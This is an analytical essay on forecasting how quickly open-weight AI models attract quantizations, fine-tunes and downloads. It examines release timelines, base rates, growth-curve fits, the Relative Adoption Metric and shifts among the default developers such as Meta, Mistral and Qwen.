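By 2026 some people were preparing derivatives before the parent model was released. The account huginnfork reserved two pages for quantizations of Qwen3.8-27B "ahead of the upstream release" and promised to add the weights as soon as Alibaba published the model. Those pages were created before the parent's page, so calculating the delay from creation times gives a negative number. The date when weight files were first uploaded is a better measure of when a derivative appeared.

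The founder of an app called Atomic Chat wrote on Qwen's discussion page for the same model that Qwen had released it "today" and that Atomic Chat had already made 16 quantizations. The founder compared them with 20 files from Unsloth, lmstudio-community and ggml-org, so at least 36 quantizations existed on or very close to release day. The post is undated, but Hugging Face's collection identifiers begin with a coded creation time, and the one for Atomic Chat's collection decodes to 12 August 2026.

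Atomic Chat's speed led to errors. Another user inspected its files and found that eight of the sixteen, including the one recommended for 16-gigabyte cards, stored one component at a different precision than the documentation stated. Anyone writing a question about the "first quantization" should specify whether a faulty one counts.

Official derivatives of Tencent's Hy3, which has 299 billion weights, were slower to appear. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of fifteen notable releases from June and July, dates Hy3 to 2 July and reports that Tencent released its own quantizations in GGUF, the llama.cpp format, within eleven days. Others may have published quantizations sooner. The survey also includes Inkling, a 952-billion-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released with a 4-bit version on the first day, so there was no delay to forecast for that version.

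Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository was public by late July 2026. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* is a community quantization of the model, but its date is unclear. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open models, dates GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to 4 September. It records the model's downloads but not its derivatives.

The table below puts these releases together. Days count from the release, or from the leak for LLaMA.

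| Release | Date | First quantization | First fine-tune | Derivatives after 7 days | After 30 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 22 Aug 2022 | unknown | September 2022 | unknown | unknown | Stability AI; Kamachee and colleagues |
| LLaMA | 24 Feb 2023, leaked 3 Mar | day 7 (llama.cpp) | day 10 (Alpaca) | unknown | unknown | makers' announcements |
| Llama 2 | 18 Jul 2023 | about day 1 | by day 3 | unknown | unknown | Meta; TheBloke; Stability AI |
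| Mistral 7B | 27 Sep 2023 | about day 1 | about a week | unknown | unknown | Mistral; TheBloke |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | by day 7 | unknown | over 550 | unknown (over 800 on day 13) | Praas; fdaudens |
| gpt-oss | 5 Aug 2025 | day 0 | by mid-August | unknown | unknown | OpenAI; Morris |
| Hy3 | 2 Jul 2026 | by day 11 | unknown | unknown | unknown | *Four weeks of open weights* |
| Kimi K3 | by late July 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Moonshot AI; qtum |
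| Qwen3.8-27B | about 12 Aug 2026 | day 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown | Qwen |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 Sep 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Interconnects |

The 30-day column is entirely blank. A forecaster can fill in much of it for releases since 2022 using the creation times on Hugging Face, allowing for deleted models and missing parent tags.

### What sets the delay

Software support matters most for quantizations. Gerganov needed a week to make LLaMA run on a laptop. Llama 2's smaller versions were so similar to LLaMA that his program, llama.cpp, could run them almost immediately. But the 70-billion-weight version had a different arrangement of attention layers, which relate words to one another, so llama.cpp didn't support it until 23 July, five days after the release.

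A similar comparison helps explain the rush of Qwen3.8-27B derivatives. According to documentation reproduced by FriendliAI, a merge of that model with Qwen3.6-27B combined 1,199 tables of weights one by one. The two models' tables had the same names and shapes, and their configuration files differed only in a recorded software version, so tools that worked on the older model needed little change. But a user of one of huginnfork's quantizations reported that it did not work with the current version of vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models. A derivative may not be usable until some days after it is uploaded.

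A model's large size need not delay quantization much. According to Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide, the model takes up 1.56 terabytes at full precision. Someone with a one-gigabit connection can download it in about three and a half hours, and a rented server can compress it. Size does limit who can use the result. Unsloth's 1-bit version still needs 594 gigabytes, and its top prediction for the next word fragment matches the original's only about 79% of the time. By comparison, the Qwen3.8-27B file that Atomic Chat recommends for a 16-gigabyte card takes 13.8 gigabytes and matches its original 92.4% of the time.

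At 16 bytes per weight, fully fine-tuning a 27-billion-weight model takes about 432 gigabytes of memory, or six 80-gigabyte chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 44.8 terabytes, or 560 such chips. Training a LoRA takes less memory, but holding Kimi K3's frozen weights still requires at least twenty chips, while a 4-bit copy of the Qwen model fits on one good gaming card. Companies will therefore probably make most of Kimi K3's early fine-tunes.

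Companies may release derivatives long after the original model. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes Cogito v2.1, which the American company Deep Cogito released in November 2025, as a fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 had been out for eleven months by then. Deep Cogito may have started late, so this is weak evidence about how long the work takes, but it shows that a 30-day window can miss an important derivative of a large model.

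Fine-tunes appear sooner when a recipe already exists. The Stanford team produced Alpaca's data by adapting a method that other researchers had published in December 2022, and Vicuna's makers built on Alpaca's training code. FreeWilly2 came out three days after Llama 2 because FreeWilly2's makers had already assembled their training examples. gpt-oss came with a recipe. A forecaster can check whether there is a dataset and a script that people have already used on the previous version of a model. If both exist, the remaining delay is mostly training time. People have less to reuse when the model is of a new kind, such as one that writes text in a different order.

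A restrictive licence is more likely to delay the first fine-tune from a company or university than the first from a hobbyist, since derivative makers often ignore the parent model's terms. LLaMA's terms did not stop anyone from running the leaked weights, but they changed what careful institutions published. A few days after announcing Vicuna, LMSYS released it as a set of differences that users had to add to LLaMA's weights themselves. Hugging Face says R1's MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, made it straightforward for companies to adapt the model. But R1 also came with a detailed account of its training and enormous publicity, so we can't tell from its first weeks how much the licence contributed.

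### How long good derivatives take

The first fine-tune is rarely the best. Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, collected scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each well-known base model, they recorded every fine-tune that beat all earlier ones and how many days after the base model's release it appeared. They left out merges because their parentage was too complicated.

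Within days, the best fine-tune of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 improved on the base model by more than 10%. Fine-tunes of the first LLaMA and Mistral 7B improved on their base models by about 15%, but took longer. Models with more derivatives have more chances to produce a record, so Vake and colleagues also divided each improvement by the logarithm of the number of derivatives. On that measure, people found most of the useful changes in about a month, and progress slowed afterwards.

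A month is a reasonable first guess for how long a small, popular model takes to yield most of its easy gains. This guess applies only to the abilities the leaderboard tested and to models whose makers chose to enter them. Some makers trained on material similar to the test questions, which produces quick gains that carry over poorly to other work. The guess also fails for Microsoft's Phi models, which barely improved. Vake and colleagues suggest that Microsoft had already tuned them close to their limit.

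### The first month and the first year

Most records cover either a launch or a long-run total. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) covered both for the same releases in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*. They counted forks of the official GitHub repositories of seven models or model series (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma, Llama, Llama 3 and Mistral), with at most one fork per user per repository, and plotted the running totals over 31 and 361 days from release. They split the forks into a Chinese and an American series, and describe uptake as similar at first, with the American series levelling off earlier.

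Jin and colleagues split forks between the two countries only roughly, assigning a fork to China if it happened in hour 17 of the day or earlier, and to the United States if it happened later. GitHub's public event records use Coordinated Universal Time. If these hours do too, the "Chinese" series would cover eighteen hours of every day, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York, and the American series would cover mainly American afternoons and evenings. The difference between the plateaus may therefore reflect time zones as much as countries.

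The forks are also a poor substitute for derivatives. DeepSeek-R1's GitHub repository holds a paper and some documentation but no weights, so forking it is like bookmarking it. Someone can fork it in a second on launch day, but fine-tuning the model takes longer. A fork curve should rise and flatten sooner than a derivative curve for the same model.

Forecasters can borrow the design. Counting from each model's release date makes old and new models comparable, and the two windows show how much of the first year's activity falls in the first month. Suppose two models each have 600 derivatives by day 31, but a year after release the first has 1,000 and the second has 3,000. The first month then accounts for 60% of the first model's total and 20% of the second's.

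Downloads suggest roughly when launch interest fades. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) followed DeepSeek models for up to 75 days and found that growth in their downloads slowed after several weeks. It attributes the slowdown to users having already adopted the models and to newer models drawing people away. Whole model series behave differently. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, cites the steady daily flow of new Qwen derivatives as evidence that launches alone do not drive adoption. Developers keep building on older Qwen models between releases, so a company's average daily rate of new derivatives is a bad estimate of the rate for any one model in its first week or its tenth month.

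### From the table to a base rate

Suppose the question is whether someone will publish a quantized copy of a new language model within seven days. The table has nine rows for language models. Six of them had a quantized copy by day 7, taking llama.cpp's first day as the date for LLaMA, and three (Hy3, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) are unknown. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as before, gives a base rate of 7 out of 11 (64%) if all three unknowns are failures and 10 out of 11 (91%) if all are successes.

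Missing dates matter more with a one-day deadline. Llama 2, Mistral 7B, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8-27B each had a copy within about a day, but LLaMA did not. R1 is now also unknown, because its seven-day total doesn't show when the first copy arrived. The estimate therefore ranges from 45% to 82%, depending on the four unknown cases. Looking up the first upload for each of them would take an afternoon and would improve the forecast more than any statistical refinement. If the new model already runs in llama.cpp, the forecaster could also drop LLaMA, whose copy was delayed because the software had not yet been written.

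The table has far too little data to do the same for fine-tunes. Only three of the nine language models have a first date that shows whether a fine-tune appeared within a week, and Mistral 7B's is close to the one-week cutoff.

Even a complete table would consist mostly of famous releases. R1's eight originals averaged about 69 derivatives each in seven days, while Laufer and colleagues counted only 146 for Granite 3.1 months after its release, even though Granite is not obscure.

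Downloads vary widely even among the curated picks in Artifacts Hub. Of the eleven most recent picks with listed downloads in September 2026, five had more than 250,000 in the last 30 days and six, including Tencent's Hy4 preview, had fewer than 10,000. The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. After a week, Hy4's RAM was 0.06 and GLM-5.3's was 3.39. Yet Hy4 had been the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models on other companies' servers. A model can be well known and heavily used even though few people download it, and only people who download a model can make derivatives of it.

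Choosing only releases that have derivatives introduces the same bias, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster follows 40 releases for 30 days. Twelve get a fine-tune in the first week, six more get one later, and 22 get none. Two-thirds of the 18 releases with a fine-tune got it within a week, but the base rate for a new release is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If the forecaster drops the other 22 because they have no fine-tune date, the estimate more than doubles.

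The remedy is to choose the cases by a rule that uses only what people knew on release day. For example, the rule could cover every language model with 5 to 50 billion weights that established developers released in the first half of 2026. Each release stays in the sample whatever happens to it, and the forecaster records one without a derivative as "none by day 30". A forecaster who cares only about major releases can narrow the rule to developers whose previous model drew many derivatives, since that was also known in advance.

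## Projecting how many derivatives a model will have

Base rates are useful for yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone will fine-tune a model within a week. Many forecasts require a number, which is harder to predict because a few models attract thousands of derivatives while most attract almost none. Researchers have described the growth with S-shaped curves, an equation from the study of scientific citations, and a score that compares a new model's downloads to those of earlier successes, but none of these reliably predicts how many derivatives a new release will have. A straight line has worked better, but only for Qwen as a whole.

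### S-curves

An S-curve climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The usual equation for one is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the number of derivatives at time t, K is the ceiling, and r sets the speed of growth. The family grows fastest at time t₀, when it has reached half of K.

Laufer and colleagues saw this shape in the ten largest families, but they did not fit an equation to the curves or use them to predict anything. Because they chose the families for their size, the plot can't show how often a family with promising early growth stays small.

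Early counts contain very little information about the ceiling, the number a forecaster wants. For example, two families that both grow at r = 1 per month would have nearly the same early counts if one had a ceiling of 1,000 and grew fastest at month 5, and the other had a ceiling of 10,000 and grew fastest at month 7.3.

| Month | Derivatives, ceiling 1,000 | Derivatives, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
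| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 119 | 134 |
| 12 | 999 | 9,910 |

At month 3 the two families differ in size by about 12%, a gap that a few missing parent tags could hide. By month 12 one is ten times the size of the other.

The curve is more useful once growth has clearly slowed. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, K, so doubling the total at that point gives a rough estimate of K. This works poorly for the many launches that have no slow start. DeepSeek-R1's family, for example, grew fastest in its first week, when it gained 550 derivatives. Doubling that gives a ceiling of 1,100, which the family would have passed within the first month even at the slower pace of its second week.

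### An equation borrowed from citations

In 2013 Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published an equation for how a scientific paper accumulates citations. Bhandari, Chen and Gao applied it to fine-tunes in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*:

c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- **c(t)** is the number of fine-tunes that a base model has t months after its release.
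- **m** is a constant that sets the scale. Wang and colleagues used 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. Fine-tuning has no such natural number, so Bhandari and colleagues used 1.
- **Φ** is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the quantity in its brackets is 0.
- **μ**, which they call immediacy, sets when interest arrives. Φ reaches one half at month e^μ, so μ = 0 means month 1.
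- **σ**, or longevity, sets how long interest lasts. A large σ means a slow fade.
- **λ**, or relative fitness, measures the model's appeal. As Φ approaches 1, the count approaches m(e^λ − 1), which is the ceiling.

Differentiating the equation gives the rate of new fine-tunes as λ(c + m)p(t), where p(t) rises and then fades with the model's age. The equation therefore assumes that new fine-tunes arrive faster when a model already has many, and slower as it gets old. Both assumptions are reasonable, because a popular model accumulates tutorials and tested scripts, and newer models eventually draw people away. But λ is in an exponent in the original equation, so a small error in it causes a large error in the ceiling. Raising λ by 1 multiplies the ceiling by about 2.7.

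Llama-2-7b-hf, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in Hugging Face's own format, makes a good test. The paper gives it λ = 15.3191, σ = 4.9636 and a μ so close to zero that it makes no difference. For month 12:

1. ln 12 = 2.485, and dividing by σ gives 0.501.
2. Φ(0.501) = 0.6917.
3. Multiplying by λ gives 10.596.
4. e^10.596 − 1 is about 40,000 fine-tunes.

The same steps give about 2,100 fine-tunes at month 1 and 82,500 at month 24. The curve's ceiling is e^15.3191 − 1, or about 4.5 million fine-tunes, which is more than the 3.19 million public models of every kind that Hugging Face hosted in October 2026. The curve would take about 370 years to get halfway to that ceiling.

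The equation's predictions for the first two years can be tested, unlike its prediction for 2394. The paper plots the observed count for Llama-2-7b-hf but doesn't state the number, so the test requires other data. Laufer and colleagues counted 193,010,561,824 sets of three fine-tunes that share a parent. A parent with n fine-tunes accounts for n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 such sets, so no model on the site can have had more than about 10,500 direct fine-tunes. Llama-2-7b-hf was about two years old at the time, and the equation predicts that it would have had nearly eight times that many.

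This limit covers only fine-tunes whose makers tagged the parent, while Bhandari and colleagues also searched model names. But a broader count leads to the same conclusion. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put Qwen's 151,448 derivatives at 4.7 times the number for Llama. That implies about 32,000 derivatives for all Llama models combined, three years after Llama 2 came out, whereas the equation predicts 40,000 for just one of them after one year.

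Llama 2 is not an unlucky pick. The paper lists parameters for the fifty models with the most fine-tunes, and most of the rows are unusable for forecasting:

- **Ten are failed fits**, which the paper marks with an asterisk. They are the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the 1- and 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, each in a base and a chat version, plus Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All ten have the same values (λ = 0.5, μ = 2, σ = 0.5), which would give each of these popular models a lifetime total of 0.65 fine-tunes.
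- **Ten more have a λ above 30,000.** The ceiling for one of them, OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper-small, is a number with about 128,000 digits.
- **Another eighteen have ceilings above 3.19 million**, the number of public models on the site.

That leaves twelve models. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failed fits to irregular growth and treat extreme parameters as a sign that the curve could not follow a model's history. Short histories probably contributed, because the models whose fits failed came out between July and September 2024 and each had only a few monthly totals from which to estimate the equation's three parameters. Recent models with short histories are also the ones people most want to forecast.

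The paper describes the fits as good for most models. If they are, the printed parameters may not belong with the printed equation, or the count of fine-tunes may follow a much looser rule than the others. In either case, the table is not a reliable basis for forecasts. The equation might still work with a sensible limit on λ and a full year of data, but after a year most of the forecasting questions about a model have been settled.

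### The DeepSeek-R1 download forecast

Bhandari and colleagues also used their equation and 20 days of download data to forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion cumulative downloads within 75 days. Counting from R1's release, that meant by 5 April 2025.

Lambert and Brand report that R1 had 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, more than a year after the deadline, so the forecast was at least 52 times too high.

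A comparison with the rest of the site would have exposed the problem. All the language models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million downloads in total as of March 2025, so R1 would have needed nearly four times as many as every prominent open language model combined. The eight original R1 models had 2 million downloads on day 13, and a straight line from there gives a crude but possible estimate of about 11.5 million by day 75.

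A model on Hugging Face can reach a billion downloads. 华尔街见闻, in its account of the summer survey, reports 1.55 billion in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers for search engines. Software probably makes most of those downloads automatically. R1 is far larger, and few automated systems need to load it.

The paper calls the match between the R1 data and the curve reasonable, and it may well have been, but curves that closely fit 20 days of data can still differ widely by day 75. The paper also describes R1 levelling off after several weeks. Since the observations stopped on day 20, that levelling-off comes from the fitted curve and is not evidence of when interest in R1 faded.

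### The Relative Adoption Metric

The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) requires no curve-fitting. Lambert and Brand define it as:

RAM(t) = D(t) / C₁₀(t)

D(t) is a model's downloads in its first t days. The cutoff, C₁₀(t), is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among successful models of similar size. Lambert and Brand use seven size classes, from under 1 billion weights to over 250 billion, and seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. They take the successful models from a reviewed list of the twenty most downloaded in each size class.

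Models are grouped into size classes because small models get far more downloads than large ones. Lambert (2026) reported in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* that models with 1 to 9 billion weights received more than 1.4 billion of roughly 2 billion tracked downloads. Part of the reason is that developers release many more models of that size. Among the top ten in each class, the typical small model has only about four times the downloads of the typical model with over 100 billion weights.

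For models with 1 to 5 billion weights, the cutoffs are:

| Days after release | Downloads needed for a RAM of 1 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 24,000 |
| 14 | 84,000 |
| 30 | 500,000 |
| 60 | 1.5 million |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, which is about seven times the cutoff.

RAM measures downloads, which grow differently from derivatives. The cutoff in this class rises more than sixtyfold between day 7 and day 60. At a steady pace, a model with 24,000 downloads in its first week would have about 206,000 on day 60, for a RAM of 0.14. Downloads of successful small models therefore speed up after the launch, whereas the rate of new R1 derivatives fell within two weeks. In the data that Laufer and colleagues collected, FLUX.1-dev had the most children, but the most downloaded model was one that detects sexual images.

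As a forecast of later downloads, an early RAM score has a mixed record.

| Model | RAM, day 7 | RAM, day 30 | RAM, day 90 | Downloads, day 7 | Downloads, day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.19 | 13.09 | 21.68 | 429,000 | 10.3 million |
| GLM-5 | 5.93 | 20.21 | 7.43 | 362,000 | 8.1 million |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.16 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 93,000 | 372,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.64 | 6.43 | 9.55 | 100,000 | 10.4 million |
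| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 25,000 | 648,000 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b led from the start and still had a RAM of 20.31 after 180 days. For Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.1, the early scores were a poor guide to later downloads. The two had almost the same number of downloads after a week, and MiniMax scored higher because the cutoff is lower for models of its size. By day 90, Kimi had 28 times as many downloads as MiniMax.

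DeepSeek V3.2 is more surprising. Lambert and Brand describe it as underperforming, and it stayed below 1 at every age they report. Yet their ranking of 23 May 2026 puts it fourth among models with over 250 billion weights, with 16 million downloads, so it must have gained more than 15 million after day 90. An automated system may account for many of these, and the public totals can't show whether it does. But a forecaster who expected few further downloads in V3.2's third month would have greatly underestimated its total.

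Ten of the models that Lambert and Brand present in detail have RAM scores for both day 7 and day 90. Dividing the later score by the earlier one gives ratios from 0.19 (MiniMax M2.1) to 5.8 (Kimi K2.5), with a median of about 1.2. If a new model has a RAM of 3 after a week, these ratios imply a day-90 score between 0.6 and 17, with the middle eight ratios giving scores between 0.9 and 5.8. The true range is probably wider, because Lambert and Brand chose these models for being notable. The day-7 score is a more dependable guide to whether the day-90 score will be above or below 1, since nine of the ten models were on the same side of 1 at both ages.

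The cutoffs also change. The first version of RAM, from January 2026, divided a model's downloads by the median for the top ten models instead of by the tenth-ranked model's downloads. Lambert used it to give gpt-oss-120b a day-7 score of 43, but with the later baseline the same downloads give a score of 19.19. The day-30 score for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 rose from 0.49 to 1.76. The model's recorded downloads rose from 335,000 to 1.1 million, probably because the later version adds up downloads of all the official copies of a model in different file formats. A forecasting question about RAM should name the baseline as well as the score.

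Forecasters could build a similar score for derivatives by dividing a model's derivative count at day 7 or day 30 by the tenth-highest count among similar models at the same age. This score is easier to compute for past releases than the download version. Creation dates let anyone reconstruct earlier derivative counts, apart from deleted models, while past download totals are available only if someone saved them.

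### Skewed counts and quantiles

The number of derivatives varies enormously between models. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80%. The 4,121 probably leave out most models that nobody has fine-tuned, in which case fine-tunes are more concentrated than the 1.26% suggests.

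If the 4,121 models had 100,000 fine-tunes between them, the overall average would be about 24, but the 52 leaders would average 1,538 and the other 4,069 fewer than five. Hardly any model would be near 24, so the overall average is a bad guess for the leaders and for the rest.

The average is also unstable. A random sample of 20 of these models has about a 22% chance of including one of the leaders, and the sample average is much too high if it does and much too low if it doesn't. Average downloads have the same problem. Lambert found that the ten reference models with 1 to 5 billion weights averaged 5.51 million downloads after 30 days, though a typical figure was 0.57 million. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, raised the average with 50.5 million downloads, which is why RAM doesn't use an average.

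Quantiles cope much better. A quantile is the value below which a given share of cases falls, and the median is the 50% quantile. Suppose a forecaster looks up 20 comparable releases and finds these numbers of derivatives after 30 days:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 14, 22, 40, 75, 210, 1,900

The twenty releases averaged 115 derivatives, and only two reached that number. Leaving out the release with the most derivatives lowers the average to 21 but the median only from 3.5 to 3. A useful forecast for the next release would come directly from the list, giving it a one-in-four chance of no derivatives, an even chance of four or more, a one-in-four chance of 22 or more, and a one-in-ten chance of 210 or more.

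A forecaster can also use the list to answer threshold questions, such as whether the model will have at least 100 derivatives within 30 days. Two of the 20 entries meet that threshold, which gives a probability of 10%, although the average of 115 alone would make it seem likely.

The top of the range needs the most care, because 20 cases are too few to show what a one-in-a-hundred release looks like. The total number of derivatives from a year's releases depends mostly on whether they include such a breakout. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a breakout separately, then give one range for ordinary releases and another for breakouts.

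### Launch bursts and steady growth

Interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release. Hugging Face's spring survey, citing *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, puts the average length of engagement at about six weeks. Most releases will therefore see most of their activity in the first two months, and extending the first week's pace for a year will give a projection that is much too high.

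Some models are instead slow to attract derivatives. Bhandari and colleagues noticed that IBM's models drew little fine-tuning at first and considerably more after some months. The most used models are also often old. None of the 25 most downloaded models of early 2026 came out that year, and 13 dated from 2022, according to 华尔街见闻.

Derivatives of Qwen follow neither pattern. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives a steady rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. That adds up to between 38,000 and 45,000 in the first seven months of 2026, or more than a quarter of the August total.

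Hugging Face inferred from this steadiness that launches alone do not drive adoption, but frequent launches could produce the same pattern. If a company released one model a week, and each attracted 700 derivatives over six weeks and none afterwards, the company would still gain a steady 100 derivatives a day. Alibaba has released hundreds of open models, so the bursts of derivatives after each launch overlap a great deal. Sorting new derivatives by the age of their parent model would show how many come from recent launches. This matters for forecasting because, if Alibaba stopped releasing models, derivatives that depend on launches would stop appearing within weeks, while those that come from habitual use of older models would continue for longer.

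A straight-line projection works well as long as new derivatives keep arriving. Extending the August rate from the end of July to the end of October adds between 16,600 and 19,300 derivatives to the 151,448. The resulting forecast of 168,000 to 170,800 is close to the November survey's total of more than 170,000. The dates are approximate because neither survey's exact cutoff is clear, but this forecast is far closer than the citation equation's. If the pace holds, the total will pass 200,000 between late March and mid-April 2027.

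The line is less reliable over several years. Mistral's models accounted for 57% of new language-model derivatives in December 2023, according to Lambert and Brand, and by February 2026 all European developers together had 4%. Meta's share fell from 44% to 11% in eighteen months. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a free dashboard, updated daily, that tracks downloads and derivatives by organisation. A forecaster can use it to watch for a similar decline in Qwen's numbers.

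## Predicting which models developers will build on

Since 2023, one developer at a time has supplied the default base for language models, the one people fine-tune when they have no particular reason to choose another. Each default since late 2023 has drawn between 44% and 69% of all new derivatives at its peak. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a new release comes from the current default developer and how likely that developer is to keep its position.

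### Successive defaults for language models

Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 were the usual choice for most of 2023. Lambert and Brand publish monthly shares of new derivatives that begin in November of that year. These are the figures they give for the three developers that have led:

| Month | Mistral | Meta | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | not given | 25% | not given |
| December 2023 | 57% (peak) | not given | not given |
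| January 2024 | not given | not given | 1% |
| August 2024 | not given | 44% (peak) | not given |
| February 2026 | 4% at most | 11% | 69% |

Mistral peaked three months after it released Mistral 7B. Meta regained the lead with Llama 3, released in April 2024, and Llama 3.1, released in July. Qwen began to rise with Qwen 2.5 that September. Setting aside the June 2024 spam spike, Qwen overtook Meta sometime between late 2024 and May 2025, when its share settled at 40% or more. The 69% figure may be slightly inflated, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in the month that figure covers.

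Shares by country depend on the same few companies. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from 58% to 4%. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 69%, and all other Chinese developers combined had about one percentage point, so forecasting China's share in practice means forecasting Alibaba's.

The published monthly figures stop there, but other counts suggest that Qwen kept its lead through 2026. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports 113,000 Qwen derivatives around the start of the year, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. August figures quoted by Constellation Research imply that Qwen had since gained roughly 38,000 derivatives and Llama about 5,000. That ratio of about seven to one is close to February's 69 to 11. Qwen's total kept growing at about the same pace in the autumn.

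Downloads have also shifted toward Qwen. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by an AI-run news site, credits every download of a derivative to the developer of the original base model. By that count, Qwen had 7% of language-model downloads in July 2024, 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026, when Meta had 4.6%. Meta's monthly downloads fell only 19% over the last year of that period, while the total grew 2.8-fold, so Meta lost share mainly because downloads of other developers' models grew.

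In January 2026 Interconnects wrote that dethroning Qwen that year "looks impossible overall". With a few weeks left, the forecast looks right.

### Image models

There is less data on image models. The best available count is *hf derivatives monthly*, a table on Hugging Face that lists the twenty accounts with the most derivatives. The table is undated, but its Qwen total would fit early May 2026 at the pace Hugging Face reported. Eight of the accounts appear below, and the last two columns are calculated from the table's figures.

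| Account | Derivatives | Base models | Average per base | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 271 | 497 | 70% |
| Google | 74,703 | 350 | 213 | 52% |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 17 | 2,284 | 97% |
| Meta (separate from its older "facebook" account) | 38,818 | 72 | 539 | 34% |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 55 | 246 | 44% |
| Stability AI | 12,939 | 66 | 196 | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 68 | 109 | 28% |
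| Runway | 3,334 | 2 | 1,667 | 82% |

Three of these rows show a succession of models. Runway's account hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022. Stability AI released the larger SDXL in July 2023, and Black Forest Labs, a company founded by several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers, released FLUX.1 in August 2024. On Hugging Face, Flux now has three times as many derivatives as all of Stability AI's models.

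The table doesn't show when either handover happened, and it undercounts derivatives of the older models. Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, so later derivatives may list a re-upload as their parent. Hobbyists also posted much of their work on the older models to Civitai. Some model families are also split between accounts. OnomaAIResearch, twentieth on the list, has 3,010 derivatives, mostly of an anime model fine-tuned from SDXL.

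The table also can't show whether newer models have displaced FLUX.1. It puts all of Black Forest Labs' models in one row and mixes Alibaba's image model, Qwen-Image, with its language models, so some of Qwen's 94,320 adapters are presumably for making pictures. Lambert and Brand's 69% doesn't have this problem because they exclude image generators. Someone could settle the dates, at least for Hugging Face, in an afternoon by collecting each model's derivatives and sorting them by creation time.

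### Testing the explanations for Qwen's lead

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the August survey, reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. Other common explanations are high benchmark scores and good software support. Qwen has all five advantages, so forecasters can't tell from its success which ones matter. Developers with only some of them are better test cases.

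Availability in small sizes is the best-supported predictor of which models developers will build on. Small models get most of the downloads, and in February 2026 six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Each new default since 2023 also arrived with a strong model of 7 or 8 billion weights. But Google's Gemma also comes in small sizes and has stayed at about 10% of new derivatives, so small sizes seem to be necessary but not sufficient.

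Meta's share had been falling since August 2024, so its release of Llama 4 in April 2025 isn't a clean test of the effect of leaving out small models. Llama 4 had no version under 100 billion weights, while Qwen3, which Alibaba released the same month, came in sizes from 0.6 billion up. The lack of small models may have prolonged Meta's decline, but it can't have started it.

Much of the gap in total derivatives comes from how many models each developer releases. Qwen has 3.5 times as many derivatives as Meta's row in the table, but 3.8 times as many base models, so its average per model is slightly lower. Llama models have mostly been out longer, so Qwen's may still gain derivatives faster. But publishing many models isn't enough. Nvidia and AMD each posted more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else according to 华尔街见闻, and neither is among the top twenty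 accounts. Many of their uploads are existing models optimised for their own chips, which hobbyists have little reason to build on. Black Forest Labs reached third place with 17 models.

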